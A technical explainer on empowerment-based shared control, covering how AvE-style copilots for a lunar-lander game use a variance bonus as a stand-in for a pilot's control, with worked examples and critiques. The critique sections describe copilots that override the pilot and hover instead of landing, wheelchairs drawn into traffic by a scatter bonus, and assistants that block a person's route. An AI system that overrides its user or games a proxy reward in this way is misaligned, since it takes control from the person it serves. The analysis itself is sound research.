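# Empowerment-based shared control: copilots that raise a pilot's control without knowing the goal

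## Shared control and the idea of empowerment

In shared control, also called shared autonomy, a person and a software copilot steer one machine together. A typical case is a person, called the pilot, landing a small craft by remote control. The pilot has a landing site in mind and steers with a joystick or a few keys. The copilot receives each command before it reaches the thrusters and can pass it on, change it or replace it. The pilot needs help because the craft keeps its momentum, a thruster burn shows its effect only after a moment, and a tilt has already grown by the time the pilot reacts. *Empowerment as a metric for Optimization in HCI* (Trendafilov, Murray-Smith and Polani, 2015) cites earlier experiments in which lag alone raised completion times and error rates.

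*Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) opens with the division of labour between a person and a computer flying a quadrotor, a drone with four rotors. Flying is hard for the person because there are many things to control at once, while the computer is good at keeping the craft level. But the computer has difficulty choosing a landing site, since the right one may depend on what the person plans to do next.

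Shared control differs from a shared workspace, where the assistant has a body of its own or moves objects around the person. Javdani, Admoni and colleagues (2017) studied both in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming*. In their shared-control task, a person used a joystick to guide a robot arm that picked up bites of food, and the software moved the same arm. In their workspace task, a person wrapped boxes while a robot stamped other boxes from the same set. They call both "shared autonomy", though many other researchers use the term only when the person and the software control a single machine. A robot that clears a path leaves the person's own movements alone, but a copilot that corrects a thruster command overrules the pilot, even if only briefly, so success in a shared workspace is weak evidence that the same idea will work on a shared joystick.

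### Guessing the goal

The usual way to help someone whose goal is hidden is goal inference: the software estimates the goal from the person's actions and then acts to help reach it. Suppose a craft hovers between a left pad and a right pad, and the copilot starts with even odds. It also needs a model of the pilot. Say that a pilot who wants the left pad presses "left" 80 percent of the time, and a pilot who wants the right pad does so 20 percent of the time. The pilot now presses "left". Bayes' rule multiplies each goal's prior probability by the probability of that press under that goal, then rescales the results so that they add up to one:

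P(left pad | "left") = (0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.8

After a second press of "left", the figure is 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04), or about 0.94, and by then most copilots of this kind would begin steering toward the left pad.

All of this depends on the 80 and 20 percent figures. A pilot who wants the right-hand pad but is approaching it too fast will press "left" to brake, and two such presses leave the copilot 94 percent sure that the pilot wants the left-hand pad. Reddy and colleagues point out that people's commands can be wrong in systematic ways, and that standard goal inference, which works backwards from a model of behaviour, then fails to recover what the person wants. Such errors are to be expected when a craft is hard to fly.

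The list of goals can also omit the one the pilot has. If the pilot wants to land on a flat patch of ground between the pads, the copilot's probabilities for the two pads still add up to one, so no sequence of key presses can lead it to infer that the pilot wants neither. Goals that people can recognise but not easily write down are especially likely to be missing from the list.

Waiting for a confident prediction also delays assistance. Javdani and colleagues found that in the feeding task, a system that waited took 29.4 seconds on average to reach its confidence threshold, and assisted for only 31 percent of the time. Their alternative keeps the whole probability distribution over goals and chooses actions that help with several at once, such as moving the fork towards all the bites on the plate. People using it reached their goals faster, and with less joystick input, than with the predict-first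 system. An assistant can therefore help while it is still uncertain about the goal, but this method still needs a set of possible goals and a model of how people pursue each one.

Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE* (Assistance via Empowerment), propose to do without both. They also raise a problem that even perfect inference would not solve. If heavy objects block a hallway, a robot can clear a path, or it can pick the person up and carry them through. Either way the person reaches the goal, but only clearing the path leaves them in charge. The researchers therefore train their assistant to increase what the person is able to do, whatever the person wants. Such an assistant is goal-agnostic, meaning that it keeps no explicit list or estimate of the person's goals, though its training may still include a reward for reaching the goal.

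### Measuring control in bits

To train software to increase someone's control, one needs a number for control. The number comes from information theory, and specifically from mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. For a sequence of actions A and the state S_T that follows it, starting from state s, the definition is

I(A; S_T | s) = H(S_T | s) − H(S_T | A, s)

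Here H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits; a fair coin toss has one bit. The first term is the uncertainty about where things will end up before the actions are known, and the second is the uncertainty that remains afterward.

Trendafilov and Murray-Smith (2013), in *Information-theoretic characterization of uncertainty in manual control*, give the example of a window with an "OK" and a "Cancel" button, each of which the user presses half the time. If the buttons reliably do different things, each press carries one bit of information about the outcome. If "Cancel" acts like "OK" one time in ten, this falls to about 0.76 bits. If each button produces either result at random, it falls to zero, and the user has no control despite still having two buttons.

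Empowerment is the largest value that this mutual information can take:

E(s) = max over p(a) of I(A; S_T | s)

The maximum is taken over p(a), which ranges over all probability distributions on action sequences. Jung, Polani and Stone (2012), in *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*, show why it is needed with the example of an agent that has 100 actions, 99 of which lead to one state and the last to another. If the agent chooses among them with equal probability, the mutual information is about 0.05 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits), which suggests almost no influence even though the agent can reach either of two states. The maximum occurs when half the probability is on the one action that leads to the second state, and it equals 0.69 nats, or one bit.

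T is the horizon, the number of time steps ahead at which the result is measured. Whoever does the calculation has to choose T, and the choice can change the answer. The action sequences are open-loop, meaning each is fixed in advance and runs to its end without correction. Real pilots watch and adjust, so on a noisy craft the open-loop figure can understate what they could achieve. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) instead starts from a closed-loop version from 2011, in which actions can respond to what the agent observes. The open-loop definition is still used, for instance in *A Unified Framework for Empowerment and Predictive Control* (2026).

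p(a) is used only to measure a state, and it also does not describe what anyone will do. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) stress in *Empowerment* that the measure concerns only potential influence. An agent at the edge of a cliff gains an option from being able to jump, and keeps that option as long as it doesn't jump. An assistant can therefore use the measure without knowing the person's plans, but the measure also counts options that the person may never notice or manage to use. For this reason, some later work uses effective empowerment, which counts only the information carried by people's actual behaviour.

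### A person in a corner

When nothing is random, each action sequence leads to exactly one state, so the second entropy term is zero. The first term is largest when every reachable state is equally likely, so empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of states the person can reach.

A person stands in the corner of a square grid and can move one cell in any of four directions or stay put, with T set to two moves. Heavy blocks fill the only two neighbouring cells, so the person can only end up in the corner, and empowerment is log2 1 = 0 bits. An assistant then pushes one of the blocks one cell further along the wall. Now the person can stay in the corner, step into the vacated cell, or step there and then step away from the wall. With three possible final cells, empowerment rises to log2 3, or about 1.58 bits.

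| Situation | Cells reachable in two moves | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Corner, both blocks in place | 1 | 0 bits |
| Corner, one block moved by one cell | 3 | 1.58 bits |
| Corner, no blocks | 6 | 2.58 bits |
| Open floor, far from walls | 13 | 3.70 bits |

The assistant has learned nothing about where the person is going, but it has a reason to move the block. Its choice of push can depend on the horizon, the number of moves considered. The assistant could instead have pushed the block away from the wall, into the cell diagonal to the corner. The person could then also reach three cells within two moves, so the two pushes score the same. Within four moves, on a five-by-five grid, the person can reach nine cells if the assistant pushes the block along the wall and eight if it pushes the block away from it.

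Only distinct outcomes count toward empowerment. Du and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that operates four doors for a person. Door A is too small for the person to pass through, and door D leads to the same place as door C. Opening B and C therefore gives the person as much empowerment as opening all four. A robot that tried to guess the goal might open only B for someone who wanted C.

### From artificial agents to assistants

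Empowerment began as a motive for an artificial agent acting on its own behalf. In *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005) wanted a general substitute for the goals that designers write by hand for each task. One inspiration was the board game Othello, where players do better, other things being equal, if they keep more moves available. The paper summarises the principle as "keep your options open". In its grid experiments, an agent looking five moves ahead has 5.93 bits of empowerment everywhere on an open grid. A fixed box lowers the figure slightly for a nearby agent because it blocks some paths. A pushable box raises it, to as much as 7.79 bits, because the agent can also decide where the box ends up. Because the paper defines empowerment over what the agent can sense, the figure returns to 5.93 bits everywhere if the agent cannot sense the pushable box.

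Trendafilov and Murray-Smith had twelve people steer a simulated car along a moving road on a phone, under three settings whose calculated empowerment was 1.58, 0.49 and 0.06 bits. Noise in the car's movement produced the first drop, and an added delay produced the second. Participants spent significantly less time off the road in the best setting than in either of the others. Performance did not differ significantly between the two worse settings, and Trendafilov and Murray-Smith suggest that the smaller gap in empowerment may be one reason. But noise and delay make steering harder on any theory, and the experiment included no assistant, so the result shows that the measure tracks difficulty, not that raising it is the best way to help.

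Work on companion characters in computer games extended empowerment from an agent's own options to someone else's. Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton (2016), in *Intrinsically Motivated General Companion NPCs via Coupled Empowerment Maximisation*, built a companion for a simple dungeon game. It chose its moves using a weighted sum of the player's empowerment (0.5), its own empowerment (0.2) and its influence on what the player senses (0.3). The last term kept it from wandering off. Death reduces empowerment to zero, so the companion shot enemies that threatened the player, even though no rule required it to.

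It also needed two changes. Because it looked only two moves ahead, it ignored attacks on a player with health to spare, until its designers made injured characters' actions less reliable. It tended to keep out of the player's line of fire, because its model treated a fatal shot from the player as no less likely than any other action, so the designers removed such shots from its predictions. The evidence comes from staged scenes with no human players.

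Salge and Polani (2017), in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, applied this argument to robots. In one of their simulations, a laser beam blocks a person's path but cannot hurt the robot. The person's empowerment is highest when the robot stands in the beam, so a robot that maximises it will shield the person. The person's empowerment is low when the robot stands right beside them, because it is then in the way. Salge and Polani acknowledge that the robot needs a workable model of what the person can sense and do, and that with a short horizon it will resist restrictions that would benefit the person in the long run.

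They note that control over a single variable is limited, so if one agent has all of it, the other has none. A robot in a room can often add to a person's options without reducing its own, but on a shared craft, the more freedom the copilot has to act, the less the pilot has.

Du and colleagues tested the idea in two settings, a simulated grid with movable blocks and a lunar-landing game in which the copilot shares the controls. They say their method is the first, to their knowledge, to use the concept behind empowerment successfully with real people in an assistance task. The 2013 steering study does not contradict this claim, because it did not involve assistance. The claim is limited to the concept behind empowerment because exact empowerment was too slow to compute during live play. The copilot that people flew with was instead trained on a variance bonus, a substitute that is faster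 to compute and is based on how widely random simulated flights scatter.

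## How the empowerment copilot is built and trained

AvE trains its assistant by reinforcement learning: a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and comes to prefer actions that bring more reward in the long run. Du and colleagues keep that procedure and change the reward:

R(s_a, s_h) = R_original(s_a, s_h) + c_emp × E_human(s_h)

Here, s_a and s_h are the states of the assistant and the person. R_original is the task's existing reward, which in the general formula covers needs unrelated to the person's particular goal, such as avoiding collisions. E_human estimates the person's empowerment, and the empowerment weight, c_emp, sets how much that estimate counts. When c_emp is zero, the formula reduces to ordinary reinforcement learning.

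The assistant maximises the sum of rewards over time, with later rewards counting for somewhat less. It can therefore make a move that briefly reduces the person's options if that move opens up more later. The method treats the person's actions as part of how the state changes after the assistant acts, rather than modelling their behaviour separately.

### The copilot underneath

For the lunar-landing game, Du's team started from the copilot of Reddy and colleagues, which learns an action value for every command it could send to the craft. An action value is the total future reward that the copilot can expect if it sends that command now and chooses well afterward. A neural network estimates these values. In training, the software takes the network's value for a command it has sent and moves it closer to

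r + γ × (value of the best command in the next state)

where r is the reward for that step and γ, a number below one, discounts the future. This is Q-learning, or deep Q-learning when a multi-layer network does the estimating. The reward for a landing arrives only at the end of a game, but repeated updates carry it backward to the commands that led there. Reddy's team ran the updates between games, because updates during play can make the controls lag.

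The network takes the pilot's current command as input, along with the state of the craft. It processes the command like any other sensor reading, and learns during training which readings go with which rewards.

Reddy and colleagues' copilot first discards every command whose value falls too far below the best, then executes the remaining command closest to the pilot's. Always executing the highest-valued command could override the pilot much of the time. The researchers wanted to avoid this because people steer by watching what their own commands do, and a pilot whose commands have no visible effect may start to give worse ones.

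A tolerance called α, between 0 and 1, decides how far is too far. A command with value Q stays in if

Q − Q_min ≥ (1 − α) × (Q_max − Q_min)

where Q_min and Q_max are the lowest and highest values on offer. Suppose that the craft is falling fast and the pilot presses "left" with the main engine off. The values below are invented for the example, and closeness is the number of parts (side thrusters, main engine) that a command shares with the pilot's.

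| Side thrusters | Main engine | Value | Stays in at α = 0.6 | Parts shared with the pilot's command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | 0 | no | 1 |
| left | off | 1 | no | 2 |
| right | off | 3 | no | 1 |
| off | on | 9 | yes | 0 |
| left | on | 8 | yes | 1 |
| right | on | 10 | yes | 0 |

The threshold is 0.4 × 10 = 4, and three commands meet it. Only one of them shares anything with the pilot's command, so the copilot steers left and switches on the main engine. At α = 0 it would execute "right" with the engine on, whatever the pilot pressed. At α = 0.9 the threshold drops to 1 and the pilot's own command is executed. In their lander study with people, Reddy's team set α to 0.6, and to 0 whenever the pilot pressed nothing, which gave the copilot full control.

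The 2018 reward had two parts. One penalised speed and tilt, which are dangerous wherever the pilot wants to land. The other, given at the end of the game, was a large reward for landing at the right site or a large penalty for crashing or flying out of bounds.

### Flying and training with the bonus

The game, Lunar Lander, puts two flags at a random spot on the ground in every round, and the player has to land between them. Du and colleagues' copilot receives the craft's position, velocity, tilt and rate of rotation, and whether its legs touch the ground, but not the position of the flags. It also keeps a record of the pilot's last 20 inputs, which would cover 0.4 seconds of play at the 50 frames per second used in the 2018 experiments. The 2018 copilot used only the current input, because Reddy's team had found that more effective.

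The pilot and copilot choose from the same six actions, listed in the table. At each training step, the software calculates the bonus by simulating ten flights from the craft's current state with random commands and measuring how widely the end points scatter. It multiplies the result by c_emp and adds it to the reward for that step. With simulated pilots, Du's team tried values of c_emp from 0.00001 to 10 and got the best results with 0.001.

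Action values include expected future rewards, so the bonus also affects the values of earlier commands. A command that brakes a fall may earn little at once, but its value rises if it leads to high-bonus states some steps later. As the values of braking commands rise, a pilot's command that lets the craft keep falling is more likely to drop below the selection rule's threshold and be rejected.

A finished copilot does not need the simulated flights, since the network's values already reflect them. In the study with people, though, each copilot played 500 practice games with a simulated pilot and then kept learning during play, so the bonus had to be quick enough to compute live. The bonus also requires a simulator that can start from any state the craft gets into, whereas the 2018 method learns without any model of how the craft moves. A computer game comes with such a simulator, but for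 a real drone somebody would have to build one.

### From counting outcomes to measuring scatter

Computing empowerment exactly is impractical here, largely because six commands over ten steps already give about 60 million action sequences. The standard procedure, the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm (given in *Empowerment*), starts with every sequence equally probable, then repeatedly shifts probability toward sequences whose outcomes differ most from the average outcome. Each round must go through every sequence. Other methods train neural networks to estimate empowerment or a lower bound on it, but Du and colleagues judged these too demanding for training with a person at the controls.

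The copilot estimates empowerment with a method that takes less computation, adapted from *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2014), which used it for an agent in a block world modelled on Minecraft. Without noise, empowerment depends only on the number of reachable states, so one can estimate it by trying a sample of action sequences and counting the different states they reach. Reaching a state once is enough to count it, because the same sequence will always reach it.

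If a random sequence ends in a state with probability p, at least one of m sequences reaches that state with probability 1 − (1 − p)^m. With ten equally likely states, ten sequences reach 6.5 of them on average. If one state has a probability of 0.91 and the other nine have 0.01 each, ten sequences reach only 1.9 on average, although true empowerment is 3.32 bits in both cases. Salge and colleagues used distributions like these to show that uneven distributions need far more samples.

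In continuous space, counting breaks down, because almost every simulated flight ends at a slightly different point. Du and colleagues measure spread instead:

1. Start the simulator in the craft's current state.
2. Draw a random command and let the craft move one step. Do this T times.
3. Record where the craft ends up.
4. Repeat from the start until there are N end points. For the lander, N is 10.
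5. Put all the recorded numbers into one list and return their variance, the average squared distance from their mean.

Taken literally, the last step combines horizontal and vertical positions in a single list, so the variance can be above zero even when all flights end at the same point. For example, ten flights that end at 0 across and 1 up have a variance of 0.25. Computing a separate variance for each coordinate would avoid this.

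### Where variance and empowerment part ways

Three small cases show what the substitution changes. A craft moves along a line, and only its final position, in metres, matters. In the first case, half the commands reliably take it to 0 and the other half to 10. In the second, each command reliably takes it to one of sixteen positions spaced 0.1 metres apart, and each position is reached equally often. In the third, a gust carries it to 0 or 10 with equal probability, whatever the command.

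| Case | Variance of end points | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Two reliable outcomes, 10 m apart | 25 | 1 bit |
| Sixteen reliable outcomes, 0.1 m apart | 0.21 | 4 bits |
| Two random outcomes, 10 m apart | 25 | 0 bits |

The bonus for the first case is more than a hundred times that for the second, even though the second offers sixteen distinguishable outcomes and the first only two. Some pilots might still prefer the first case, since ten metres of reach can be worth more than sixteen positions within a metre and a half. But the bonus is clearly wrong in the third case, where it is as high as in the first even though the pilot has no control at all.

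The error comes from not subtracting the variance due to chance. Empowerment leaves out the uncertainty that the commands do not resolve. Variance can similarly be divided into a part that the commands explain and a part that comes from chance, but the bonus includes both.

The variance also differs from empowerment because it uses random commands, whereas empowerment assumes the most informative choice of commands. The agent described earlier has 1 bit of empowerment because one of its 100 actions leads to a second state. If the two states are 10 metres apart, the variance under random actions is 0.99, compared with 25 in the first case above. Ten random trials have a 90 percent chance of missing the rare action, which would give an estimate of zero.

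There are conditions under which variance is a reasonable guide. Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Empowerment Estimation for Unsupervised Stabilization*, and *A Unified Framework for Empowerment and Predictive Control* both work with systems in which the outcome is a linear function of the commands plus Gaussian (bell-curve) noise. In one dimension, and with the most informative commands, empowerment is then

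E = ½ log2 (total variance / noise variance)

When the noise variance is 1, a total variance of 16 gives 2 bits and a total of 64 gives 3 bits, so the state with more scatter also has more control. But if the noise variance is 16 in a gusty region, a total of 64 there gives only 1 bit, and it still gets the same bonus as 3 bits in calm air.

Variance and empowerment scale differently even where the noise is constant. Raising empowerment from 2 bits to 3 adds 48 to the variance, and raising it from 3 to 4 adds 192, so the bonus favours wide scatter more and more steeply. Recording positions in centimetres instead of metres multiplies the variance by 10,000 but does not change empowerment. The weight of 0.001 therefore suits one game and one set of coordinates, and a designer with a different craft would have to search for a new weight.

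### The pendulum and the pedestrian

To support the substitution, Du and colleagues plotted the bonus across a pendulum's states next to the known empowerment values. Empowerment peaks when the pendulum stands upright. Gravity amplifies a slight push in either direction from there, so even a weak motor can steer the pendulum into many different states. At the bottom, gravity keeps pulling the pendulum back. *Control Capacity of Partially Observable Dynamic Systems in Continuous Time* (2017) uses the same contrast to explain empowerment. The bonus also peaks when the pendulum is upright and, like empowerment, is low in states where the pendulum has too little energy to swing to the top.

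Zhao and colleagues, two of whom also worked on AvE, think any plausible empowerment estimate must peak at such a balancing point. They also found that some existing estimators matched the true pattern in simple cases but not in more complicated systems, so a match on one pendulum is limited evidence that the estimate is right for a lander. The two plots are also matched only in overall shape, with no figure for how closely they agree. If the noise is the same in every state of the pendulum, the comparison cannot reveal the kind of error that the gusty region causes.

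A reviewer of the paper by Du and colleagues for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS raised that mistake. The reviewer imagined a wheelchair that uses the bonus to "empower" its occupant at a busy road. Using the pedestrian crossing almost always ends with the person on the other side, while jaywalking can end in many ways. Because the simulated outcomes of jaywalking scatter more, the bonus could steer the wheelchair into the traffic. True empowerment would not count that scatter as control, because the occupant does not decide what the cars do. The reviewer also pointed out that the sampling method behind the bonus seemed to apply only to deterministic worlds.

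Two other reviewers had related complaints. One thought "empowerment" was a strong word for something so different from the original definition, and the other called the bonus an engineering solution that the researchers had not explored in any detail.

Du and colleagues acknowledge that the bonus assumes homogeneous noise, meaning the same amount in every state, and a high signal-to-noise ratio, meaning that commands move the craft much more than chance does. They add that noise which varies between states can distort the bonus, and they leave a rigorous study of its properties to later work. The decision to accept their paper lists the same assumptions among the paper's clear limitations.

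The objection probably matters less for Lunar Lander than for a wheelchair, because the game has no traffic and the craft obeys the same physics wherever it flies. A drone near buildings, where the wind changes from one corner to the next, would be more like the reviewer's example of a road.

### What the copilot learns about the goal

Du, Tiomkin and colleagues write on their project page that their method makes it easier for people to reach whatever they want even though the agent has "no information about their goal". This description fits the general formula, where R_original leaves out anything specific to the goal, but not the lander copilot, whose training reward depends on landing between the flags.

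The copilot never receives the position of the flags, but the reward and the record of the pilot's inputs together let it learn something about where they are. Take a craft midway between two possible sites. Suppose that the command "right" is worth 10 when the pilot wants the right-hand site and 2 when the pilot wants the left-hand one. A network that cannot see the site will learn an average of the two, weighted by how often each site goes with the inputs it has received. If a run of "right" inputs comes from pilots bound for the right-hand site 80 percent of the time, the value after such a run is

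0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 2 = 8.4

After a run of "left" inputs, the odds are reversed and the value is 3.6. The network doesn't store a list of sites or the 80 percent figure, but its values are close to those the inference would give.

A 2018 experiment with a simulated pilot suggests that this does happen. The pilot steers left or right toward the landing site but never fires the main engine, so on its own it always crashes. Reddy and colleagues trained one copilot with this pilot and another without a pilot. When each was then paired with the pilot, the copilot trained with it landed successfully in 46 percent of games and the other in 2 percent. Learning only to keep the craft steady would not explain this gap, because the copilot would not know where to land. The size of the effect is uncertain, since the same kind of pairing succeeded in only 6 percent of games in the paper's main comparison.

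The difference nearly vanished with a simulated pilot that knew how to land but reacted slowly. This pilot landed in 29 percent of games with the copilot that had trained alone, and in 31 percent with one that had trained alongside the pilot. Evidently not every pilot needs a copilot that can infer its intentions, and some mostly need help with the flying.

Du and colleagues acknowledge that reinforcement learning in the 2018 method will "implicitly attempt to infer the goal from the human input", though they consider this very hard to learn. The same applies to their own copilot, which has the same kind of landing reward and a longer record of inputs. The reviewer who raised the jaywalking case asked whether the lander copilot already mixes goal-agnostic and goal-oriented assistance, which the paper describes as future work. In substance it does, although it keeps no explicit list of goals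 and so cannot fail because the right landing site is missing from the list.

Training still requires the landing reward, because the empowerment bonus alone would reward the copilot for keeping the craft hovering. The pilot's goal doesn't have to be written down, but training this way needs a signal that the craft has reached it. The game provides that signal automatically. In the 2018 experiment with a real drone, the experimenter pressed a button to confirm that the camera pointed at the right object.

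Copilots with and without the bonus both received the landing reward, so any average difference in their results should come from the bonus.

### Whose control the bonus measures

The second term of the reward is called human empowerment, a name that fits a shared workspace better than a shared craft. Du and colleagues' algorithm computes it from the state of the craft, the physics of the simulator and random commands sent straight to the thrusters. The calculation leaves out the real pilot's behaviour and the copilot's tendency to pass commands on or replace them. The bonus therefore measures how far a random operator with direct access to the thrusters could scatter the craft. Du and colleagues note that the shared system's empowerment is "coupled", because pilot and copilot control the same lander, but they do not separate the pilot's share.

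Two copilots can take a craft through exactly the same states, and collect the same bonus at every step, while giving their pilots different amounts of control. Suppose one passes on every command of a skilled pilot, and the other discards every command and flies its own routine, which happens to follow the same path. The second pilot has no control over the next state, while the first has log2 6, or 2.58 bits, if each of the six commands would lead to a different state.

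Measuring the pilot's own control would require sending the random commands through the copilot before they reach the craft, so commands that the copilot discards would produce no scatter. Training would be slower, because the copilot's network would have to run at every step of every simulated flight, and the bonus for a given state would keep changing as the copilot learned.

A later method, Empowerment via Successor Representations (ESR), does take both parties' behaviour into account. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) defines its effective empowerment by comparing the distribution of future states that follow one particular action of the person with the distribution that follows the person's actions on average. Both distributions are calculated as if the person and the assistant will keep behaving as they do now. If the assistant overrides everything, the person's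 choice of action makes no difference, so the two distributions are the same and the measure is zero.

*Scaling Empowered Agents* (2026) draws the distinction in general terms, between potential empowerment, which scores a state, and effective empowerment, which scores a set of policies (ways of behaving) from that state. The variance bonus is a rough proxy for potential empowerment. Effective empowerment has its own drawback, because a pilot who only ever presses one key scores zero even if the craft responds perfectly to every command.

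Other parts of the AvE lander's design keep the pilot involved. The selection rule from 2018 favours the command closest to the pilot's, and the landing reward encourages the copilot to respond to the pilot's inputs, which are its only information about where the flags are. But Du and colleagues found that when the empowerment weight, c_emp, is too high, the copilot tends to override the pilot and hover.

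## Does more control mean more success? The theory

A copilot that hovers keeps the craft where different commands could still send it to many different places, yet its pilot never lands. Du and colleagues had expected empowerment to make goals easier to reach, and *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) describes the appeal of later versions in much the same way. Spelled out, the argument has three premises:

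1. The person wants to bring about some particular state.
2. The more states the person can reach, the likelier it is that the wanted state is among them.
3. A person who can reach the wanted state will reach it.

If all three hold, an assistant can raise people's success without knowing what they want.

### Where counting options works

With both blocks in place, the person boxed into the corner of a five-by-five grid can reach one cell in two moves. If the goal is equally likely to be any of the 25 cells, the chance that it is within reach is 4 percent. That chance rises to 12 percent when the assistant moves one block, and to 24 percent with no blocks. Without noise, the chance is 2^E / n, where E is empowerment in bits and n is the number of possible goals, so each extra bit doubles it.

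A similar result holds when actions have noisy effects. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, compare empowerment with a measure of goal attainment in a single choice with k possible outcomes. If every outcome is a possible goal and the person always picks the best action, their result implies that the average chance of success is at least 2^E / k, where E is empowerment in bits. For the unreliable "Cancel" button described earlier, which acts like "OK" one time in ten, empowerment is 0.76 bits. This gives a lower bound of 85 percent, while the true average is 95 percent.

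Despite the guaranteed minimum, a state with more empowerment is not always better. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, generated 1,000 random environments of 50 states each, with eight actions and five outcomes. Every outcome was a possible goal, and the simulated person always chose the best action. Their rank correlation of 0.58 implies that empowerment and the average chance of success put about 79 percent of pairs of states in the same order. Empowerment was therefore a useful guide, but these conditions were close to the most favorable possible for the argument.

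### Options that nobody wants

People care about only a few of the states they could bring about. One of Ruiz-Serra's examples amounts to a control panel on which a person has three moves and a robot decides which half works. One half has seven switches nobody cares about, and the other has four buttons that each deliver one thing the person might want.

If the switches work, the person can flip any one of the seven or do nothing at each of the three moves, which makes 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 possible histories, or 9 bits. If the buttons work, the person can obtain one of four things at any of the three moves, or nothing at all, which makes 13 histories, or 3.70 bits. A robot that maximises empowerment will choose the switches, so the person will get none of the four things. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues count whole histories here, but counting only final states leads to the same choice, with 6 bits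 for the switches and 2.32 for the buttons.

A lander is more like this panel than like the grid. It can have many combinations of mid-air position, speed and angle, and the pilot wants to end up in almost none of them.

The pilot may also care about the route. If the pilot wants never to enter a certain room, the final state can't show whether that goal was met, because the pilot might have gone in and come out again. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) compares two small worlds that have equal empowerment at every horizon. In one, the agent can choose an intermediate stop and a final state independently, while in the other it cannot. The first offers more control, but its empowerment is no higher because empowerment depends only on control over the final state.

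### Why a copilot might never land

Landing ends the pilot's options. *Empowerment* argues for keeping options open, but only with "everything else being equal", and that condition doesn't hold here because the pilot wants to land.

A toy model shows when the bonus outweighs the landing. It leaves out nearly everything about the game:

- Landing pays L once, and then the game is over.
- Hovering pays a bonus b at every step, and can go on forever.
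- The discount g, written γ in the previous section, makes a reward one step later worth g times as much.

Hovering forever is worth

b + g × b + g² × b + … = b / (1 − g)

Landing at once is worth L. Hovering therefore wins when

b > (1 − g) × L

With L = 100 and g = 0.99, the threshold is b = 1, so a bonus of one point per step is enough to outweigh a landing worth 100 points.

Hovering for k steps and then landing is worth H + g^k × (L − H), where H is the value of hovering forever and L is the value of landing at once. This always lies between L and H, so the best plan is either to land at once or never to land. Since b is the empowerment weight multiplied by the bonus for the hovering state, a small increase in the weight can switch the copilot from one plan to the other.

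The threshold also falls when landing is risky. Suppose 60 percent of attempts succeed and a crash costs 100 points. An attempt is then worth 20 points on average, and hovering scores higher once b exceeds 0.2. A designer who raises the weight to help weak pilots may therefore find that those pilots are the first to end up hovering instead of landing.

A time limit does not change the condition for a copilot that knows the time remaining. It still gains from waiting one more step whenever b + g × L is more than L. When that holds, it would hover until the last moment and then land. But the inputs that Du and colleagues list for their copilot include no clock, so it cannot plan a last-minute landing. If it must either land now or hover until time runs out, with a penalty of 100 for running out, the threshold is about 4.06 for a game of 50 steps. At 1,000 steps, the maximum that Du and colleagues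 allowed in training with simulated pilots, the threshold is back to 1.00 because discounting has shrunk the penalty to almost nothing.

The problem is a general one in reinforcement learning. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes a similar warning that bonuses for novelty can lead a program to seek new states instead of finishing its task. A standard remedy, potential-based shaping, gives each state a score and adds a bonus at every step equal to g times the new state's score minus the old state's score. If hovering has a score of S and a finished game has a score of zero, hovering forever now receives −S in total and landing receives L − S, so landing is better by L however large S is. *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) extends the method to arbitrary bonuses and proves that it leaves the best policies unchanged.

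The remedy would suit the lander, whose reward already includes the landing, but it would defeat AvE's more general purpose. If the original reward contains nothing about the person's goal, a bonus that cannot change the best policy gives the assistant no lasting incentive to help. Such a bonus also could not make the assistant clear a path for someone instead of carrying them. A bonus that does either must be able to change the best policy, so it could also make the assistant's behavior worse.

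### A goal at the end of a tunnel

A person can lose options on the way to a goal even when the episode doesn't end. For example, a person might be standing against the wall of a large room, at the mouth of a dead-end tunnel one cell wide and at least three cells deep. They want to reach the far end and stay there. The figures below again count the cells they can reach within two moves.

| Situation | Cells within reach | Empowerment |
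|---|---|---|
| At the mouth of the open tunnel | 11 | 3.46 bits |
| At the far end of the tunnel | 3 | 1.58 bits |
| Outside, with a block in the mouth | 9 | 3.17 bits |

When an assistant pushes a block into the mouth, the person's empowerment immediately drops by 0.29 bits. But it then stays at 3.17 bits, instead of 1.58, for as long as the person would have stayed at the goal. An assistant that maximizes total empowerment over time can therefore do better by shutting the person out.

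A longer horizon solves this case. If the person has enough moves to reach every cell from anywhere, the far end of the tunnel scores as well as the middle of the room, and blocking the tunnel only reduces the number of cells they can reach. A longer horizon doesn't help with landing, because landing removes options permanently. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* gives the example of a family that has a child and so gives up many possible holiday destinations. Nobody would want an assistant that discouraged them from having children for that reason.

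### Reachable is not the same as reached

When a craft is hard to fly, the fact that a pilot can reach an outcome is weak evidence that they will. In a game without noise, a landing that almost any command sequence achieves and a landing that only one sequence in 60 million achieves count equally toward empowerment, though a pilot will manage the first and almost never the second.

Empowerment also doesn't measure whether the controls do what people expect. If a copilot swaps "left" and "right", each key still has a distinct effect, so empowerment is unchanged. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues give an example with two goals and an interface that delivers the intended one 90 percent of the time. An observer learns 0.9 bits from the outcome about which goal the person was pursuing. After a swap, the observer still learns 0.9 bits, but a person who keeps pressing the same keys never gets what they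 want.

They prove that people who can reliably attain many distinct goals must have high empowerment. AvE needs the converse, but they show that high empowerment does not ensure that people can attain even one goal. Inferring success from control requires an assumption about how people use their control.

### Effective empowerment and a bound on reward

Effective empowerment, which reflects how the person and the assistant actually behave, is the expected value of

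Σ g^t × I(a_t; s₊ | s_t)

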